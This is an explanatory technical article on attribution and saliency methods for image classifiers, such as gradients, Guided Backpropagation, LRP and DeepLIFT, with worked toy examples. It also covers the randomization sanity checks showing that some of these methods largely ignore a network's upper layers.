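# Sanity checks for saliency methods: why some attribution methods ignore a network's upper layers

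## How a heat map is computed from a network

An attribution method is a technique for explaining one output of a neural network. It gives each input feature a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to the output, and the array of scores is called an attribution map. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the map has the shape of an image. People usually display it in colour and call it a saliency map or a heat map.

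The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and these scores determine which class the network predicts. Yet some popular methods give almost the same heat map after a researcher replaces that layer's weights with random numbers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2020) conclude that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the network's prediction faithfully.

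The finding matters because engineers want heat maps mainly for checking models. A classifier can score well for a bad reason, and a good map would expose it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists the main hopes as debugging models, meeting regulatory demands for explanations and finding hidden bias. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a prediction, so the doctor can learn the model's weaknesses and compensate for them. All of these uses require the map to depend on the model being checked.

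### From pixels to class scores

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In most image classifiers that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If $x$ is the input, $h_0 = x$, and $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, then the output of that layer is

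$$h_l = \max(0,\, W_l h_{l-1}).$$

Each entry of $h_l$ is the activation of one neuron, and each row of $W_l$ holds the weights of one neuron's incoming connections. Real layers also add a constant, called the bias, to each neuron. Sixt and colleagues absorb it into the weight matrix to keep the formula short. Convolutional layers slide one small set of weights across the whole image. They fit the same formula, with a matrix that repeats those weights in many places and has zeros elsewhere.

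The last layer, layer $n$, normally has no ReLU. Its outputs $f(x) = W_n h_{n-1}$ are the logits, the raw scores of the classes, and the class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so attribution methods usually start from the logit instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason in a related setting.

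The forward pass computes all these numbers in order, from the pixels up to the logits. Layers near the logits are called upper layers, and those near the pixels are called lower layers.

### The gradient as a product of matrices

The gradient of a logit gives the logit's rate of change with respect to each input feature. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no hidden layers, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the map consists of the model's parameters, and changing them changes the map. With weights of 3 and 0.5, a small change in the first input moves the output six times as much as the same change in the second. Replacing the weights with 0.2 and −4 makes the second input more important, and increasing it now lowers the output.

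A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to it using a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image, the logit is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off.

The backward pass computes this gradient by the chain rule, starting at the logit and working down to the pixels. For class $k$ the result is

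$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1\, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1}\, W_n^T v_k.$$

The vector $v_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros everywhere else, which selects the class. Each mask $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that was active in the forward pass and a 0 for every neuron that the ReLU set to zero. The superscript $T$ marks a transposed matrix, whose rows and columns are swapped because the signal now travels backward through the connections. (Sixt and colleagues also write a mask at the last layer, which makes no difference for a class with a positive logit.) Networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-50, add an identity matrix to some of the factors, but their gradient is still a product of matrices.

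The computation runs through this product from right to left. The first step, $W_n^T v_k$, selects row $k$ of the last weight matrix as the initial backward signal, a vector with one number for each neuron in the layer below. The mask $M_{n-1}$ then sets the entries of inactive neurons to zero, and $W_{n-1}^T$ passes the result down one layer. These two steps repeat with each layer's mask and weights until the signal has one number per pixel value.

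For example, a toy network might have two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes, cat and dog. If the input is $x = (2, 1)$ and the rows of $W_1$ are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the three sums are 3, 1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative sum to 0, so $h_1 = (3, 1, 0)$. If the cat row of $W_2$ is $(1, 2, 5)$ and the dog row is $(1, -1, 3)$, the logits are 5 for cat and 2 for dog.

The backward pass for "cat" starts from the cat row, $(1, 2, 5)$. The mask sets the last entry to zero because the third neuron was inactive, giving $(1, 2, 0)$. Multiplying by $W_1^T$ gives $1 \cdot (1, 1) + 2 \cdot (1, -1) = (3, -1)$, which is the map for cat. The same steps for dog give $(0, 2)$, so the map depends on the class, as it should. If the cat row is replaced with arbitrary numbers, such as $(-1, 1, 4)$, the map for cat becomes $(0, -2)$, and the first input, which had the largest value before,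 now has a value of zero.

A layer's activations depend only on the weights at or below it, so re-initializing the last layer leaves every mask and every lower matrix unchanged. The new weights affect the map only through the vector $W_n^T v_k$ at the far right of the product, and all the lower matrices act on that vector before it reaches the pixels. Re-initializing several upper layers changes more factors, including the masks among them, but these are also at the right-hand end. A map can therefore be insensitive to the upper layers only if the lower part of the chain turns very different incoming vectors into nearly the same pattern of pixels. According to Sixt and colleagues, the product of matrices in the true gradient does not do this.

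### Methods that keep the true gradient

The oldest gradient map is the gradient itself. A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute derivatives as the pixel's score. This takes one backward pass. They also had some evidence that the maps contain information about where objects are. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge and reached an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, using a network trained on class labels but no boxes.

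Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. In a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, the amount that feature $i$ adds to the output. For cat in the toy network it gives $(6, -1)$, which add up to the logit of 5. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with value zero therefore always scores zero. If zero encodes black, the pixels of a black ball on a white background score zero however much they affected the output.

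Both of these methods use the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but by $x = 1$ the curve has flattened, an effect called saturation, and its slope is only about 0.034. A gradient map would therefore show the feature as nearly irrelevant, even though it produced the whole output.

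Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt.$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is entry $i$ of the gradient at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the saturated example the method returns the full 0.993. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half for this case, which cannot be right because the scores would then add up to only half the output, but it would not change how a rescaled heat map looks. The two methods also give the same result in the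 toy network. It has no biases, so shrinking its input towards zero switches no neuron on or off, and the gradient stays constant along the line.

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the visual noise in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply even when the change in the image is too small for a person to see. They therefore make many copies of the image, add random noise to each, compute a map for each copy, and average the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well for their network, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

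The method described in *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It computes the gradient of a logit with respect to these grids, averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the grids with these weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse because the grids are small (7 by 7 positions in ResNet-50), and software has to enlarge it to the size of the image. The gradient passes through only the layers above the last convolution, so these upper layers set the weights directly, without a long chain of lower-layer matrices in between.

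Other methods also send a signal backwards through the network, but at some layers they replace the gradient's rule with a different one. These methods produce the maps that stay largely the same when the last layer's weights are randomized.

### Methods that only query the network

Perturbation methods alter the input, run the forward pass again and record how the output changes. They don't inspect the network's weights or compute gradients. Occlusion, the simplest of them, slides a patch of neutral colour across the image and scores each position by how much the logit drops.

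LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts masked out and fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on these copies, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when that feature is added to those already present, over every order in which the features could be added. With $d$ features this requires $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use sampling or approximations.

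Such methods work on any model that returns an output, but they are slow. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that adding them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The masked images can also look like nothing in the training data, in which case a falling score may reflect how unusual the image is more than the importance of the missing part. These methods are still sensitive to the last layer, because they use only the network's outputs, and randomizing that layer changes the outputs.

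### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Nobody has the correct heat map for an ordinary network and photograph, so we can't find the best method by comparing its maps with the right answer. Part of the difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a map has one unknown score for each feature, but the scores have to account for only a single number, the prediction, so infinitely many maps fit. "Importance" has no agreed mathematical definition that would single out one of them.

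Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature example to show how reasonable definitions of attribution can disagree. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and let both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are valid because each explains the change in output from a different starting point. On real models the disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

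Human judgement does not supply a correct map to compare against. An annotator can draw a box around the husky, but if the network relied on the snow, a map that highlights the dog matches the box but is wrong about the network. Removing the highlighted pixels and measuring the fall in score again creates unnatural images. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are conditions, such as completeness, that any reasonable method should satisfy. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest requirement that also needs no correct map. To be useful for debugging a model, a method must produce maps that change when the model's parameters change.

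## Methods that change the backward rules

The gradient's backward pass treats positive and negative numbers alike. A neuron that lowers the score for "cat" passes a negative signal towards the pixels, which can cancel a positive signal that reaches the same pixel by another route. Modified backpropagation methods replace the gradient's rule at some layers with their own. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several such methods and found that they differ mainly in how they carry the signal through ReLU and convolutional layers. Some of the replacement rules remove negative values at one of these two types of layer. According to Sixt and colleagues, negative values are crucial for the upper layers to keep their influence on the map.

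### Rules that clip the backward signal

The first of these methods came from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they used the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), an existing design for unsupervised learning, to probe a trained classifier. The user runs an image forward through the classifier, picks one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and maps the result back to the pixels with three operations per layer.

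The first operation undoes max-pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region of a grid, so DeconvNet records the position of each maximum during the forward pass (Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches) and puts the backward signal back at that position. The second operation sets every negative entry of the signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reason that because the ReLU makes every activation in the forward pass zero or positive, a valid reconstruction of those activations should be too. The third operation multiplies the signal by the layer's transposed weights.

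That argument makes sense for a reconstruction, but a gradient is a list of rates of change, and these can validly be negative. Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient and found that the pooling and weight steps are the same and only the ReLU step differs. Let $z_j$ be the input to the ReLU of neuron $j$ in the forward pass, and let $r_j$ be the backward signal arriving from the layer above. The gradient passes $r_j$ down where $z_j > 0$ and puts zero elsewhere. DeconvNet passes $r_j$ down where $r_j > 0$, whatever the value of $z_j$.

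Zeiler and Fergus had some success using the pictures to improve an earlier ImageNet classifier. They saw artefacts in its second layer and traced them to the large steps with which the first layer's filters moved across the image. Smaller filters and smaller steps removed the artefacts and improved classification. All the faults they repaired this way were in the lowest two layers.

DeconvNet's ReLU step doesn't use the forward values, so the image influences the backward pass only through the pooling switches and the size of the starting activation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) concludes that in a network without pooling layers, the method yields an average pattern for the neuron and doesn't explain the individual image.

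Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) ran into this problem in *Striving for Simplicity* because their classifier had no pooling layers. DeconvNet gave clear pictures for the network's lowest layers but no recognizable structure for the higher ones. They reasoned that a low-level neuron learns to respond to roughly one pattern, which can be drawn without reference to an image, while a high-level neuron responds to many different patterns, so its picture has to depend on the specific image.

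Their remedy, Guided Backpropagation, applies both conditions at once. The signal passes only where $z_j > 0$ and $r_j > 0$. In the matrix notation used for the gradient, one layer of the backward pass is

$$r_{l-1} = W_l^T \max(0,\, M_l\, r_l),$$

where $M_l$ is the mask of active neurons and $r_l$ is the signal at the output of layer $l$. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop the signal from neurons that reduce the activation they were trying to visualize. They state openly that neither DeconvNet nor their own method computes a true gradient.

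A layer of three neurons shows the differences:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value before the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal from above | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient passes down | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeconvNet passes down | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation passes down | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first neuron was active and lowered the output. The gradient keeps this information, while the other two methods discard it. The second neuron was inactive, so a small change in its input would have had no effect, yet DeconvNet gives it the largest signal of the three.

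In the toy cat-and-dog network, Guided Backpropagation gives $(3, -1)$ for cat, the same as the gradient, because both active hidden neurons have positive weights to the cat logit. For dog, it removes the contribution of the second hidden neuron, whose weight is −1, and the map changes from $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 1)$. DeconvNet gives $(-2, 4)$ for both classes. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers, but both maps come mainly from the third hidden neuron, which was inactive for this input and contributed to neither score.

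As the toy maps show, a map can contain negative numbers despite the clipping at the ReLUs, because the pass ends with a multiplication by the first layer's weights, which can be negative. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out in a Guided Backpropagation map only if at least one path links it to the output through active neurons, with a positive derivative at every step. Such a path isn't sufficient, because the rule clips the total signal at each neuron, and a strong negative connection into the same neuron can outweigh the positive path. Because the condition is strict, these maps contain many more zeros than gradient maps, which is one reason they look clean.

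Springenberg and colleagues judged the methods by eye. To give DeconvNet its switches, they added max-pooling to their network after training, and Guided Backpropagation still produced much sharper pictures. Because adding pooling so late might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network that had used max-pooling from the start and got the same result. Neither comparison tested whether the highlighted pixels determined the network's output.

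RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, is a stricter version of the same idea. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suspected that gradient maps look noisy because networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random pixels, and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, but the gradient in that corner was not zero. They therefore proposed to drop unimportant neurons at every layer of the backward pass. With $h_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, the rule is

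$$r_j \;\to\; \begin{cases} r_j & \text{if } h_j\, r_j > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile $q$ of the products $h_j r_j$ in that layer. At the end, the method multiplies the signal by the input and sets negative results to zero. (Sixt and colleagues describe the threshold as a percentile of the gradient, but the definition by Kim and colleagues uses the product.)

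Kim and colleagues defend the product with a small example. Let the output be $h_1 + 10h_2 - 100h_3 + 1000h_4$ and the activations $(3, 2, 1, 0)$, so the contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one neuron may pass, selecting by activation keeps the first, and selecting by gradient keeps the fourth, which contributed nothing. Selecting by the absolute size of the product keeps the third, which lowered the output. Selecting by the signed product keeps the second, which they prefer because a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit. This choice is defensible for finding what supported the prediction, but it discards the largest single influence on the output.

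With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad reduces to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, apart from the final removal of negative scores, so the setting of $q$ matters a great deal. In their ImageNet examples, Kim and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed between $q = 20$ and $q = 80$. They suggest this is because most activations in a ReLU network are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero over this range. For a picture of a butterfly, values between 80 and 90 highlighted the insect and nearby flowers, and values above 95 left mainly the spots on its wings. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) finds that the final multiplication by the input biases the map against certain colours, and proposes leaving it out. The same defect makes black pixels vanish under gradient times input.

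### Rules that share out relevance

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, is designed to divide a classifier's output among the pixels, so that positive scores mark evidence for a class and negative scores mark evidence against it. LRP sends a quantity called relevance backward through the network. The output neuron being explained starts with relevance equal to its own score, and LRP then distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons below.

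Their main requirement is conservation. The relevance in every layer should add up to the same total, the score $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j R_j^{(n-1)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}.$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input. Conservation resembles the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, but it applies at every layer. It doesn't specify how to divide relevance among the neurons in a layer, and Bach and colleagues use a linear model to show that it permits unreasonable maps. For example, dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would preserve the total, but it would give every feature the same sign as the prediction, including features that counted against it.

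Their basic rule, now usually called LRP-z, divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of a lower neuron and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ above, then its contribution is $z_{ij} = h_i w_{ij}$. The sum entering neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the bias. The lower neuron receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

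Suppose a neuron has relevance 1, no bias, and contributions $(2, -2, 1)$ from three inputs. The contributions add up to 1, so LRP-z gives the inputs relevance $(2, -2, 1)$. The total is still 1, so relevance is conserved, although the first input receives twice the neuron's relevance.

This can get out of hand when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were 0.01, the denominator would also be 0.01, and the three inputs would receive 200, −200 and 1. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, LRP-ε, adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

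$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

with the sign taken as positive when $z_j$ is zero. For the original contributions and $\varepsilon = 1$, the inputs receive $(1, -1, 0.5)$. The total is now one half, because the constant has absorbed the rest. A bias of 1 would have the same effect under LRP-z, so exact conservation also requires a network without biases or some way of counting their share. A value as large as 1 does occur in practice: *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses it for the classification layer of networks that examine tissue samples.

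The second remedy, LRP-αβ, divides positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

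Any bias is added to the sum that matches its sign. In the example, the positive contributions 2 and 1 have shares of two thirds and one third, and the single negative contribution has all of the negative share. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the inputs receive $(4/3, -1, 2/3)$, which again sum to 1. No input can receive more than α times the neuron's relevance, so the values stay bounded even when the contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second term drops out and the total becomes α times the neuron's relevance, unless the software handles this case separately.

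The sign of β is easy to get wrong. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the setting that later papers call "α = 2, β = 1" is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the original. They illustrate their formula with $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. For the example neuron, these values would give scores of $(1/3, 1/2, 1/6)$, so the input that lowered the neuron's value would get the largest positive score.

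### The z+ rule

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the negative term altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j.$$

This is the z+ rule, which gives the example neuron's inputs $(2/3, 0, 1/3)$. Sixt and colleagues describe the rule's purpose as following the positive evidence for a prediction. Excitation Backprop and LRP with $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ both use this rule, and Deep Taylor Decomposition uses it at every layer whose inputs come from a ReLU. For layers that can receive negative inputs, such as the one that takes pixels as input, Deep Taylor Decomposition has separate rules, also designed to keep relevance from becoming negative.

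Deep Taylor Decomposition provides a theoretical motivation for the rule. Bach and colleagues had already described how to explain a function using a Taylor expansion. Their method finds a nearby input where the function is zero, called a root point, and assigns each feature its derivative times its distance from that point. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies this to one neuron at a time. The result depends on the choice of root point, much as Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline.

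One way to bring the example neuron's value from 1 down to zero is to shrink only the inputs with positive contributions. These contributions add up to 3 and have to fall to 2 to balance the −2, so each shrinks by a third. The first and third inputs therefore get scores of $2/3$ and $1/3$, and the second gets zero because it hasn't changed. These are the scores of the z+ rule. Shrinking all three inputs to zero together instead gives $(2, -2, 1)$, the scores of LRP-z. Both root points make the sum zero, and nothing in the expansion itself requires the negative contribution to disappear.

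The z+ rule leaves out negative contributions, which can be important. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to handwritten digits and examined the score for 6 on a picture of a 2. The lower part of the digit received high positive relevance because it resembles a 6, but the arc at the top received strong negative relevance, and the total score was negative. The z+ rule can't separate the two parts by sign. It gives every input a zero or positive share of the relevance, so no pixel can end up with the opposite sign to the score at which the pass began.

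The toy network gives a smaller contrast. The z+ rule produces $(4, 1)$ for cat and $(4/3, 2/3)$ for dog, so both maps rank the first input highest. Gradient times input gives $(6, -1)$ for cat and $(0, 2)$ for dog, so the first input scores highest for cat and zero for dog.

### Why LRP-z equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-z produces the same map as the gradient multiplied by the input, even though it divides by the sum at every neuron and never computes a derivative. The proof proceeds down the network one layer at a time.

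Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation, $R_j = h_j g_j$. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the logit itself and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU neuron has $h_j = z_j$. In the LRP-z formula the factor $h_j$ in the relevance therefore cancels the denominator $z_j$, and the lower neuron receives

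$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j\, g_j = h_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = h_i\, g_i.$$

The last step applies the chain rule. Inactive neurons contribute nothing because their activation, and so their relevance, is zero. The relation therefore also holds for the layer below, and at the pixels it is $R_i = x_i\, \partial f_k / \partial x_i$. In the toy network, LRP-z gives $(6, -1)$ for cat, the same as gradient times input.

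According to Sixt and colleagues, the result holds only for networks made up entirely of linear layers (including convolutions), ReLUs and max-pooling. The derivation also requires $\varepsilon = 0$, nonzero sums $z_j$ that include the bias, and a backward pass that starts from the logit. Starting from 1 instead divides the whole map by the logit. This may be why Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues state the equivalence only up to a scaling factor in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

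The cancellation fails with other activation functions. Bach and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped function, in one of their digit classifiers. When the sum is 2, tanh is 0.96, so LRP-z multiplies the signal by $0.96/2 = 0.48$. The gradient instead multiplies it by the slope of tanh, which is 0.07.

For ReLU networks, the equivalence makes LRP-z a gradient method rather than a modified one, and Sixt and colleagues classify it that way. A finding about "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of its rules the researchers used.

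### Signal directions estimated from data

All the rules so far use the weights to determine what matters. Kindermans and colleagues, who published PatternNet and PatternAttribution in 2018, questioned this approach even for a linear model. A trained neuron's weights both pick up the signal and cancel the noise that comes with it, so a heat map made from the weights mixes the two.

Suppose the first input is a signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = d$. A neuron that should output the signal needs the weights $(1, -1)$. If $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, gradient times input gives $(6, -5)$. The scores add up to the correct output of 1, but most of their size comes from noise, and the second input has a large score although it contains no signal.

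The two methods estimate the direction of the signal from the way the inputs vary together in the data. For a neuron with weight vector $w$ and input $h$, the estimate is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\, w}{w^T\, \mathrm{cov}[h]\, w},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, with signal and noise independent of each other, the formula yields $a = (1, 0)$. This is the right answer, since the signal is present only in the first input.

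PatternNet is meant to show the signal the network has detected. It replaces each weight matrix in the backward pass with the matrix $A_l$ of these directions. PatternAttribution multiplies weights and directions entry by entry, $W_l \odot A_l$, to show how much each part of the signal contributed. For the example neuron and its output of 1, both methods give $(1, 0)$. The formula also ensures that $w^T a = 1$, so in PatternAttribution the scores a neuron passes down add up to the score it received. Weights and directions can both be negative, and neither method clips the result.

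### Differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, compares the network's output for an image $x$ with its output for a reference input $x^0$. The user chooses the reference, such as a black image or a blurred copy of the picture. DeepLIFT then divides the change in the logit, $f_k(x) - f_k(x^0)$, among the pixels.

Where the gradient uses the slope at a single point, DeepLIFT uses the ratio of two finite changes. If the sum entering a ReLU is −1 for the reference and 2 for the actual image, the output rises from 0 to 2 while the input rises by 3, and the multiplier is $2/3$. The gradient at the actual image would be 1. Because the ratio covers the whole change from the reference, DeepLIFT avoids saturation in much the same way as Integrated Gradients, without the many gradient computations. Khakzar and colleagues describe it as a fast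 approximation to that method. (The ratio is its simpler rule for ReLUs, called Rescale. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately.)

DeepLIFT also keeps positive and negative contributions apart, as LRP-αβ does, but it lets each feed the other. Let $W^+$ contain the positive weights of a layer, with zeros elsewhere, and let $W^-$ contain the negative ones. Sixt and colleagues write the rule for the positive part of the signal in a linear layer as

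$$r_{l}^{+} = M_{>0} \odot \left( W^{+T} r_{l+1}^{+} + W^{-T} r_{l+1}^{-} \right),$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two parts of the signal and the mask $M_{>0}$ selects neurons whose activation rose relative to the reference. The negative part has a corresponding rule. For example, a lower neuron might connect to two upper neurons with weights 2 and −3, and these might carry signals of +1 and −1. The first connection adds 2 to the positive part. The second adds $(-3) \cdot (-1) = 3$, because reducing something that counts against the output helps the output. If the rule allowed only positive weights to carry positive signal, the second connection would add nothing, and Sixt and colleagues identify this exchange between the two parts as the reason why DeepLIFT stays sensitive to the upper layers.

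### The rules side by side

The table shows what happens to negative values during the backward pass. A method that can carry negative values may still largely lose its dependence on the upper layers, as Sixt and colleagues found for PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$.

| Method | Backward rule | Do negative values survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, for comparison | Pass $r_j$ where $z_j > 0$ | Yes |
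| DeconvNet | Pass $r_j$ where $r_j > 0$ | Not at the ReLUs; the first layer's weights can produce new ones in the map |
| Guided Backpropagation | Pass $r_j$ where $z_j > 0$ and $r_j > 0$ | Not at the ReLUs; the first layer's weights can produce new ones in the map |
| RectGrad | Pass $r_j$ where $h_j r_j > \tau$, with $\tau \geq 0$ | Not at the ReLUs, and the final step removes any from the map |
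| LRP-z | Share relevance in proportion to $z_{ij} / z_j$ | Yes |
| LRP-ε | As LRP-z, with ε added to the size of the denominator | Yes |
| LRP-αβ | α times the positive shares minus β times the negative shares | Yes, if $\beta > 0$ |
| z+ rule (Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop, LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | Share relevance among positive contributions only | No; all scores have the sign of the starting relevance |
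| PatternNet | Multiply by $A_l^T$ in place of $W_l^T$ | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | Multiply by $(W_l \odot A_l)^T$ | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Propagate differences from a reference in a positive and a negative part | Yes, and they feed into the positive part |

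## The randomization tests and what they found

Many of the modified backward rules discard negative values, and experiments can measure how this affects the maps. Adebayo and colleagues took a network that classified well, computed a heat map, destroyed some or all of what the network had learned, and computed the map again. If the two maps are nearly the same even though the network can no longer classify, the method isn't using what they destroyed.

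Each test produces a network that lacks what the original learned. The parameter randomization test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the data randomization test trains a second network on scrambled labels.

### Overwriting the weights

Full randomization replaces every weight and leaves only the architecture (the number of layers, the sizes of the filters and the connections between them). The architecture alone can still affect a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map might show something useful about the architecture, but they would use it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

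In cascading randomization, the tester re-initializes the layers one at a time, from last to first, without restoring any of them, and computes a map after each step. Inception v3, a large image classifier, consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomized it one block at a time, in 17 steps. At each step they replaced the weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization, which rescales activations.

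Layer-by-layer randomization (the paper's term is independent randomization) randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. The appendix also includes a reverse cascade, which runs from the first layer up. A reviewer had asked whether the classifier layer would still matter most in that order.

| Procedure | Layers with new weights | What stays as it was |
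|---|---|---|
| Full | All | Only the architecture |
| Cascading, down to layer $k$ | $k$ and all above | Weights, activations and ReLU masks of all layers below $k$ |
| Layer by layer, at layer $k$ | $k$ only | Everything below $k$; above $k$, the weights but not the activations |
| Reverse cascading, up to layer $k$ | $k$ and all below | Weights above $k$, but no activations |

The top-down cascade initially leaves the lower part of the forward pass unchanged. VGG-16, for example, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. Overwriting the dense layers destroys its predictions, but the activations and ReLU masks in the convolutional layers stay the same. A method that builds its map mainly from these will produce nearly the same map. The cascade is therefore good at exposing methods that are insensitive to the upper layers, although *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization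 Based Sanity Checks* (2023) criticizes its use for ranking methods.

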